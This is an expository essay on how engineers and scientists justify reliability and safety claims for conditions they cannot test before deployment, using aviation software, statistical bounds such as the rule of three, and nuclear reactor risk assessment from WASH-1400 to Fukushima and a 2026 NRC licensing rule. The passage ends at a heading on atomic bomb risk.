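# How engineers and scientists justify claims about regimes they cannot test before deployment

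## What makes a regime untestable, and how evidence can still reach it

A system's regime is the range of conditions in which it operates, such as temperatures, loads, scale or the opportunities open to it. A regime is untestable when nobody can try the system in it enough, or at all, before people depend on the result. A trial may be too dangerous or too slow, or may use up the only chance, but engineers and scientists still have to decide whether to go ahead. Space agencies launch probes that nobody can repair, and weapons laboratories vouch for warheads they are not allowed to detonate. AI developers face a similar question about systems they have not yet built.

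Passenger aircraft are an example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types, and it wants every "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, puts this at about one occurrence per billion flight hours or less, so that nobody expects the failure in the whole working life of all aeroplanes of the type. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure by dividing the overall goal of fewer than one accident per ten million hours among the roughly one hundred failure conditions that could cause an accident in a large aircraft.

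A flight-test programme lasts some thousands of hours, so it cannot come near a billion hours. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. It does not generally accept a calculation alone either. Manufacturers combine analysis, tests and a disciplined development process, and they may cite experience with other aircraft if they can show that it applies to the new installation.

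Past experience and earlier trials therefore provide some evidence about every new system, even in an untestable regime. A system is testable in advance when the differences between test and use are unimportant. Cars meet this standard fairly well, because the car on the road is nearly identical to the one used in the crash test, and hitting a wall is a tolerable substitute for a real collision. A satellite in a vacuum chamber meets it less well, because the chamber still has gravity and the test lasts weeks, while the mission lasts years.

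### Five reasons why a regime escapes testing

*The trial is too dangerous.* Engineers would not melt the core of a full-size power reactor near a city to test whether the building holds in the radioactive material. They can heat fuel rods in a laboratory or study a small model of the building, but they must then justify applying the results to the real plant.

*The failure is too rare.* Each flight harmlessly tests the aircraft's control system, and airlines make a great many flights, but a fault that occurs once in a billion hours will almost certainly not appear in the first ten thousand. Testing more copies for longer helps, though often not enough.

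*Only one attempt exists.* An undertaking is one-shot if its failure cannot be reversed or followed by another attempt. Spacecraft come close. The University of York's *Using simulation*, a guide to assuring space systems, notes that a craft must be effectively complete before launch, when the conditions needed to test it fully are not available. A project can be one-shot even if its parts can be retried. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of an athletic-shoe start-up that can redesign its shoe many times but gets one shot at the business. A commenter on the essay distinguishes a critical try, where trying is likely to prevent further attempts, from a mere time limit. An approaching asteroid is mostly a time limit, because with enough warning a space agency can send a mission, observe the result and send another.

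*The effects take too long.* Seals harden over decades, and an organism introduced to a new habitat may spread for centuries before anyone notices. Engineers sometimes speed up ageing with heat, but then they need a reason to believe that a hot month does the same damage as thirty cool years.

*The system does not exist yet.* Superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, is an example. Researchers can experiment only on weaker systems, so any conclusion about superintelligence is an extrapolation, an inference about behaviour outside observed conditions.

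Several of these reasons often apply at once. A severe reactor accident is both rare and dangerous to stage, and a probe to the outer planets gets one attempt that takes a decade. The reasons are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. For example, a larger test fleet partly addresses rarity but doesn't help with a system that nobody has built.

### How much a failure-free record proves

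Rarity is the one obstacle whose size simple mathematics can fix exactly. Suppose a system has passed *n* independent trials without a failure, and that each trial had the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the largest *p* that remains believable, statisticians commonly ask when that luck would fall to 5%:

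(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This upper 95% bound on the failure probability is usually called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a lower one. The rule also gives the sample size needed to observe a rare event. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (BMJ, 2017).

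For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/*t* on λ after *t* hours without a failure. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of running a single copy. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

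| Claim: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing can therefore support modest claims but not extreme ones. Two papers from 1993 work out what this limit means for software in aircraft, reactors and similar settings, and both examine possible ways around it in depth.

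*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

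One possible way around the problem is to repair the program whenever it fails and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. As the testers of one program removed six bugs, its failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the fall quite well. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trend continues, which nobody could check.

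*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains these diminishing returns. Testers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that seldom appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and only another long test run can give confidence that a repair has not done so.

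The gain from software redundancy depends on separately written versions of a program failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show why testing cannot establish that they do. If three teams each write a version, the versions vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. If each version instead fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would put joint failures of any two at about one in ten billion hours. But if the true figure were one in ten million, a hundred-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would think the system hundreds of times safer than it was.

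Where joint failures were frequent enough to observe, they were a problem. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another team's fail too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards that they had counted as independent.

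Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a program receives one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems qualify, since a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second. Cheap computing has since widened the exception. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but the weak point was now the need to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct.

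### Where the confidence comes from

The 95% bound leaves a practical question open. Given a long run without failure, how likely is another? Littlewood and Strigini answered it with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the data. Take an observer with no opinion, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ clean hours, the observer's belief about the rate has the density *t*₀ · e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λ*t*) over that density gives the probability of a further *t* clean hours:

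*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When the future period *t* equals the failure-free period already observed, *t*₀, the probability of surviving it without failure is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds of surviving another thousand, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving the next million. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free observation first.

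Nobody who has watched competent engineers at work believes that all failure rates are equally plausible, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic. So they asked what an observer must have believed beforehand to give a system even odds of surviving a million hours after a test of only a thousand. In their examples, the observer already had to put the chance of survival between 46% and 50% before the test began, so the test contributed almost nothing. Other ways of representing ignorance change the details but still leave a gap of several orders of magnitude.

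The result limits what people can know about a system's reliability, but it doesn't rule out very reliable complex products, and some exist. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from many copies in long use. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a design team that achieved one failure in a billion hours would not know it had succeeded until the product had seen a great deal of service.

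Civil aviation regulators stopped asking for a measured software failure rate and asked for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini regarded as an insufficient substitute. Under British nuclear guidance, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide the rest of the required reliability. The nuclear approach seems sounder, because a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a laboratory can run. But it has not always prevailed. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini had noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years before. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical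 limit applies to all software. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on what evidence its design allows people to collect.

### When trials do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in use. If they are not, the bound of 3/*n* holds only for the test conditions. Suppose a program fails whenever two particular messages arrive together, which happens in 1% of real operation but never in the tests. A billion clean trials would suggest a failure rate below three in a billion, when the true rate in use is one in a hundred.

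Software is especially exposed to this problem. A bridge that carries 200 tonnes will carry 100, because strength varies smoothly with load, and the engineer can build in a margin between the bridge's expected performance and the point at which it fails. Software lacks this continuity because particular, unobvious combinations of events cause its failures. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for using reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* presents evidence that some defects occupy a connected region of the possible inputs. Even a program with a large defect can therefore run for a long time without failing if its inputs stay outside that region, and can fail soon after its users begin to work differently.

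The trials may also not be independent. Repeating the same test a thousand times gives an amount of evidence closer to that of one trial than of a thousand independent ones. The system may also change after the test, through wear, repair or an update, so that the results describe the system as it used to be.

### The other forms of evidence

If testing cannot supply high confidence, the observer must get most of it from other sources and have good grounds for it. Engineers and scientists draw on eight main kinds of evidence.

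- A service record is the observed history of a system in real use, in hours, flights or reactor-years. It includes conditions that no tester thought of, but it builds slowly. By the calculation of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, someone who is 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions must see about 1,000 safe missions before putting the risk of the next one below one in 10,000.
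- Decomposition means measuring the parts and calculating the behaviour of the whole. Probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts along chains of events, is its best-known form. The calculation is only as good as the model of how the parts interact, and such models usually leave out mistakes in the design itself.
- In scaled tests, engineers try a smaller or weaker version, or reproduce one harsh condition at a time. They then need a known relation between the model and the full-size system. A change of scale can bring in effects that the small version never had.
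- A validated theory is one that has predicted many past observations correctly, so that people can use it to calculate a case they have not observed. Mathematical proof can add certainty about what follows from the theory. As Littlewood and Strigini stress, though, a proof applies to a formal description of the product, and the real product may differ from the description.
- Sometimes nature has already done something that resembles the proposed act closely enough to show its effects. Such a natural experiment can involve energies or spans of time far beyond any laboratory. Its weakness lies in the resemblance, which somebody has to argue for.
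- A bounding argument settles every doubtful assumption in the dangerous direction and shows that the harm still cannot exceed some limit. Its user does not need to know the true values. The user does need the reasoning to be right, and a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can void the limit altogether.
- Expert judgement fills the gaps where data and theory run out. It also enters the other kinds of evidence, since someone has to decide which model to use and which past cases count as similar. Confidence is a poor guide to its quality: Littlewood and Strigini found the history of software engineering full of strong claims for particular methods, with little evidence behind them.
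- Provision for recovery lowers the stakes of being wrong, by means such as a spare system, a way to stop, or a channel for later corrections. It works only while the means of recovery survives. NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars could accept new software by radio, until an update in November 1982 overwrote the program that pointed its antenna and, as Yudkowsky recounts, ended contact for good.

Most real decisions rest on several of these together. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that came from a team with a good history and had also passed a long test without failure. They concluded that an observer should trust it more than on either ground alone, but not dramatically more, because the team's few earlier successes and the test are both weak evidence for meeting a requirement of one failure in a billion hours. They also found that engineers mostly combined such evidence informally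 and often unconvincingly. The safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, is meant to make the combination explicit so that others can find any step that does not hold.

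## Nuclear reactors: estimating accidents that have not happened

A power reactor's core consists of long uranium fuel rods standing in water that carries away their heat. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments it leaves in the fuel keep producing heat. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt, at about 2,800 °C. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, treated melting fuel as the only way a plant could release large amounts of radioactivity.

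The study had to estimate the frequency of core melts because there were none to count. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and reactors of the types studied had built up some 200 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a rate as high as one melt in every 67 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors, which planners then expected by the year 2000, would have 15 melts a year. Deliberately melting a full-size core would not have helped much, since one staged accident may show what a melt does but not how often melts occur.

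Earlier attempts to estimate the frequency of severe accidents had gone badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". When Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, one estimate from the limited operating data allowed for as many as one major accident every 500 reactor-years. Another, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The estimates differed by a factor of up to 20 trillion, and the AEC did not publish the update.

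### Testing the emergency cooling

At first the AEC did not need to estimate the probability of a severe accident, because it relied on the containment, the strong, nearly airtight building around the reactor. In 1966 its advisers realised that the molten core of a new, larger reactor might have enough energy to melt through the steel vessel and breach the containment. They nicknamed this the China syndrome. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then the consequence of even the worst accident had been zero. From then on, the AEC had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

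The case for safety came to depend on the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and tanks that flood the core if a pipe breaks. Wellock recounts that an AEC task force favoured making this system so reliable that nobody would need to consider a meltdown credible. The AEC shifted its research money from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. An industry body maintained that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because the industry would not allow a major meltdown.

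Semiscale, a test rig at the AEC's site in Idaho, was a loop of pipes with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In early tests, in 1970 and 1971, engineers opened a break in the loop and injected emergency water, but escaping steam swept most of it out through the break before it could reach the heaters. The AEC replied that the rig was too small and too simple to represent a power plant. It had one cooling loop where a real plant has several, and its narrow passages made it easier for steam to hold back the water. The objection was reasonable, but it also meant that a successful test in the rig would have proved little about a power plant.

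The dispute became public in January 1972, when the AEC began hearings on how well emergency cooling must perform, which continued into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that the AEC was relying on computer codes that nobody had checked against realistic tests, and some of the government's own specialists shared this doubt. Opponents also accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it.

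At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted a bounding argument. Companies could keep using codes, but the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel had to stay below 1,204 °C, even under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. For example, analysts had to add 20% to the standard figure for leftover heat. For a large break of the kind Semiscale imitated, they also had to assume that the emergency water injected while steam flow was strong was lost.

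A more realistic test followed in the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho. LOFT was a working 50-megawatt nuclear reactor, with about one-sixtieth the power of a large commercial plant. Its builders designed it to lose its coolant repeatedly. Its core was less than half as tall as a commercial one. Engineers scaled the volumes and the power together, but they could not scale everything in the same proportion. A small vessel has more metal surface for each litre of water, so its hot walls boil off a larger share of the coolant.

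The main use of LOFT was therefore to check the codes. These codes divide the plant into small volumes and calculate the pressure, flow and temperature in each over time. Some of their equations follow from the conservation of mass and energy, but others, such as those for steam dragging water along, are fits to laboratory data. Modellers predicted the result of a test beforehand and then compared the prediction with the measurements. If the same code, without adjustment, gets the result right in rigs of different sizes, there is some reason to trust it at full size.

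In the first test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the tubes reached only a little over 500 °C. Water returned to the core earlier than the modellers had expected and briefly cooled the fuel. The error was on the safe side, but researchers had to consider whether the temperature sensors welded to the outside of the rods had helped to cool them. After many more comparisons, the NRC allowed companies in 1988 to use realistic codes if they also calculated the uncertainty.

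These tests showed whether water would cool the core once the pumps delivered it, but not whether the pumps would start. Engineers therefore estimated the probability that the pumps would fail to start.

### Fault trees, event trees and shared causes

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers use two kinds of diagram to estimate how likely accidents are when none have happened yet. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and works backward to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme.

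Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the plant has three emergency pumping lines, any one of which can keep the core covered. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is the usual one.

1. Start with one line. It fails if its diesel generator does not start (5 times in 1,000), if its pump does not start (4 in 1,000) or if its valve sticks (1 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the probabilities add up to about 10 in 1,000, or 0.01.
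2. The core loses its emergency cooling only if all three lines fail. If they fail independently, the probabilities multiply: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.
3. The event tree combines this with the broken pipe. One break in 1,000 reactor-years, times one in a million, gives one core melt in a billion reactor-years.
4. The last branch is the containment. If it fails in one melt out of ten, a large release occurs once in 10 billion reactor-years.

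The multiplication in step 2 is the weak point. Suppose one line failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables all three lines at once. For example, a technician may have set all three starting sensors wrongly, or the generators may share a basement that floods. The probability of losing all three is then 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, and independent triple failures add little to this.

| Result | Lines fail independently | One failure in twenty is shared |
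|---|---|---|
| All three lines fail when needed | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Core melt, reactor-years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| Large release, reactor-years | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 million |

Allowing for one common-cause failure raises the estimated frequency of a core melt 500-fold. A fourth pumping line would lower the estimate a hundredfold if the lines failed independently, but it would not protect against a cause that disables all four. The result now depends mainly on the one-in-twenty guess for shared failures, for which data are scarcest because such failures are rare and differ from plant to plant.

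The nuclear industry made this mistake in the late 1960s when it estimated how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, thought shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. Since most plants had a disturbance every year, 1,000 reactors might have one such accident annually. Epler had allowed for causes such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect, and a defect of that sort had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called GE's estimate "nonsense". According to Wellock, other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

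The debate led AEC staff to adopt an informal goal of at most one major accident per million reactor-years. The goal for any single type of accident was one per ten million, and nobody could check either figure against experience.

### WASH-1400 and its critics

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the risk of the whole plant. Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy, and wrote: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC went ahead, partly because of political pressure. A senator had asked for the unpublished update, a court had ordered fuller environmental reviews, and the cooling hearings had damaged the AEC's credibility. The study took sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars.

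The Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The 200 reactor-years of operation without a core melt could rule out only rates at least 300 times higher, so the rest of the confidence had to come from the fault trees, event trees and component data. The executive summary gave an uncertainty of only a factor of five in either direction for the accident probabilities in its charts. It estimated that a person living near a plant had one chance in five billion per year of dying in a reactor accident, and that fires, explosions, dam failures and similar accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

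The fierce criticism led the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, to commission an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the use of fault and event trees sound and a real advance. They could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures.

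Some mistakes made the estimates too pessimistic. WASH-1400 gave little credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had in 1975 at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a cable fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Other mistakes made the estimates too optimistic, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. They also pointed out that no set of trees can be mathematically complete. An analyst can only try to show that the missing branches add little to the risk. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a melt frequency far below the limit set by operating experience.

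The industry's defenders largely agreed with critics of WASH-1400 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, though the two groups disagreed about the direction of its error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written for the electricity companies' research institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

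In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission said it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. NRC staff could still use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to rank accident sequences or compare designs where the data were good enough. An error that affects all the estimates equally makes the absolute frequencies wrong but can leave their ranking unchanged.

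### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though the containment held. After a routine disturbance, a relief valve had stuck open and let coolant escape. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, believed that the system held too much water and reduced the flow from the pumps.

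According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Three Mile Island accident restored WASH-1400's reputation because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to risk. Half a year before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had changed their priorities to reflect these findings. Research, regulation, hearings and tests had all concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The LOFT programme turned to small breaks only after the accident.

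Three Mile Island also exposed the difficulty of estimating operator error, which better component data could not remove. The fault tree in the example above includes a pump that does not start and a valve that sticks, but not a crew that turns off a working pump for reasons that seem good. An analyst can add that event, but its probability depends on the crew's training, instruments and beliefs at the time, which cannot be measured on a test bench.

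One accident could not settle whether the estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was right. By the time of a later NRC staff count, US light-water reactors, the type WASH-1400 covered, had run for about 3,840 reactor-years and had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%. The US record is therefore somewhat worse than the estimate, but quite compatible with it.

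### Prediction against the world's record

The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with low predicted accident rates. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted core-damage accidents at eight commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Two of the reactors were at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima in Japan, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years.

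The Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events, shows how surprising such a record would be if the predictions were true. With an accident rate λ per reactor-year and *T* reactor-years of operation, the expected number of accidents is λ*T*, and the probability of exactly *n* is

(λ*T*)^*n* · e^(−λ*T*) / *n*!

Under the WASH-1400 estimate, λ = 1/20,000, so with *T* = 15,247 the expected number of accidents is 0.76. Summing the formula over eight or more accidents gives a probability of about one in 700,000. The table repeats the calculation for the NRC's goal and for Westinghouse's published figure for its AP1000 reactor. The last column counts Fukushima as one accident.

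| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of 8 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC goal) | 1.5 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 210 |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.76 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 1 in 2 million (AP1000) | 0.008 | 3 in 10²² | 3 in 10¹⁶ |

Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three accidents, because all three reactors contribute operating years to the total. This is right for the average rate but doubtful for the Poisson calculation, which assumes that accidents are independent, because a single wave struck all three reactors. The last column is therefore the fairer test, and even there the low predictions fit the accident record very poorly. Raju also used a Bayesian version of the argument, which initially treats all rates as equally likely. Under assumptions favourable to the industry, it gave a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that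 the true rate was one in ten million or less, the figure Indian officials had given for two Russian-designed reactors.

This argument depends on pooling data from different reactors, which NRC staff reject. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) points out that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as nominally identical and unchanged over time. Reactors differ in design, site, operating rules and number of backup generators. For American boiling-water reactors alone, estimates from current PRAs range from about 4 to 80 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. Plants have also changed after accidents and risk studies, so the early years may not represent the later ones.

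The estimate also depends heavily on which accidents and reactors are counted. Siu and colleagues list published estimates from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. The highest comes from dividing the three Fukushima accidents by the 1,900 reactor-years of boiling-water reactors with similar containments. For American light-water reactors alone, the staff estimated about one in 3,300, with a 90% range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,250. Most estimates from recent PRAs of American plants are between one in 250,000 and one in 10,000, so the two ranges only partly overlap.

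The objection is a good reason not to estimate the risk of a particular new plant from the world average, since Chernobyl's design, for example, had little in common with an AP1000. It is a much weaker defence of very low predictions of accident risk. Raju repeated the calculation with safety improving exponentially over time and varying between regions, and still found it virtually impossible to reconcile those predictions with the record. Setting aside each accident because the plant was different or has since been repaired also risks making it impossible for any record to count against the prediction method. The sociologist John Downer has criticised this habit in reliability claims generally.

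A better defence is that parts of PRA have a track record. The NRC compared the failure rates that PRAs use for pumps, generators and similar components with operating experience and found them broadly consistent. This is unsurprising, because analysts derive the rates from that experience. Components of the same kind are numerous and fail often enough to count, so pooling their data is approximately valid. The step from the components to the plant remains unverified, because it depends on shared causes, human decisions and the completeness of the fault and event trees.

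### Hazards outside the model

The Fukushima accident showed how much the assumption that failures are independent can matter. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami far higher than the plant's defences then flooded the site and disabled 12 of its 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing per year, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

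A flood can also start the accident that the generators are meant to stop. In the example with three pumping lines, the result was low because the calculation multiplied the frequency of a rare pipe break by the small probability that the pumps fail. If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years both cuts off normal cooling and drowns all the generators, there is no second small probability to multiply by, and the core melts once in 1,000 years. That is a million times more often than in the first calculation, even though every component is as reliable as the analyst assumed.

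Critics complained that PRAs had not predicted the Fukushima accident. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought they misunderstood what such models do. His defence is partly fair, because analysts had long studied the complete loss of electric power at a plant. But they lacked a reliable estimate of how often a tsunami large enough to cause it would occur. Historical records cover only a few centuries, and extrapolating from them to the largest wave in 10,000 years requires a theory of earthquakes, which can be wrong. If tsunamis dominate the risk, a PRA is no more precise than its figures for tsunamis, however precise its figures for valves.

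Another gap, besides floods, was that early PRAs considered reactors only at full power, on the assumption that a reactor is safest when it is off. Around 1990 a French study found that the risk of core damage during low-power operation and shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power, and the NRC commissioned studies of two plants in response. Siu and colleagues report that many countries are extending their PRAs to fires, floods, earthquakes and all modes of operation. These extensions can fill known gaps, but they give no measure of the gaps that nobody has thought of.

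Outside review is one of the few ways to look for them. WASH-1400 had suffered from inadequate review, and the NRC took more care with its next large risk study. Comments on the 1987 draft led to substantial changes in both the analysis and the report, and two more reviews followed the second version, issued in 1989.

### Using a demonstration reactor as evidence

A new generation of reactor designs, many of them small and some not cooled by water, has again raised the question of what a test reactor can represent. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to license reactors faster. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that the order set an 18-month limit for approving new designs, and that critics accused the administration of reducing the NRC's independence. Law360's *NRC Targets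 Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a wider overhaul of licensing and oversight rules that is also under way.

The order directed the NRC to create a faster route to a commercial licence for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) had already authorised and tested. The NRC was to consider only the new risks of commercial use, without revisiting risks that the departments had already addressed.

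The resulting rule, which the NRC finalised in October 2026, lets companies use analyses and test data from such demonstration reactors in their applications. It was the first major change to reactor regulations under the order, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and address any change in the design, its functions, the hazards, the site or the underlying safety assumptions.

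In its April proposal, the NRC (2026) described the earlier authorisation as a third option beside the two existing ways to meet the requirement to show that a new design's safety features work. The final rule settles what the proposal left open by placing the authorisation in a separate paragraph, as a way to meet that requirement, and applicants remain responsible for satisfying all the others. The NRC issued guidance on 23 November. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes it as a voluntary roadmap that helps developers align the departments' requirements with the NRC's from the start.

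Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two anti-nuclear organisations writing with eleven others, had asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it changed the safety standard and that the Department of Energy has an interest in promoting the reactors it authorises. They also objected to the speed of the projects. One company announced in December 2025 that it would build a reactor at the bottom of a mile-deep borehole in Kansas, and planned to start the chain reaction by July 2026.

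Independence aside, the value of the new route depends on which claims the demonstration reactor has to support. A demonstration reactor can show that its fuel behaves as calculated, that coolant circulates without pumps, or that it shuts itself down when it overheats. If engineers predict these results and then measure them, they check their codes much as the LOFT team did. But two years of trouble-free running provide almost no evidence about an accident that should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

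The list of differences that applicants must address is well chosen, given past failures. An increase in size alone made the China syndrome possible, since smaller cores had not held enough energy to threaten the containment. A change of site can make a sound design vulnerable, because testing a reactor in an inland desert does not expose it to a tsunami. But applicants can address only the differences they recognise as relevant to safety. The NRC's reviewers therefore need enough time and independence to look for others, yet the order gives them less time and tells them not to reopen risks that another department considers settled.

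## The first atomic bomb and the particle colliders: ruling out a global catastrophe

People can correct their estimates of reactor risk after an accident, but physicists have twice had to consider an accident that might leave no survivors to do so. Before the first atomic bomb test, they asked whether the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth. From 1999, as larger particle colliders neared completion, they had to address the fear that a collision could destroy the planet. Because a trial run could itself have caused the catastrophe, they used bounding arguments and natural experiments to try to show that it could not happen.

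### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

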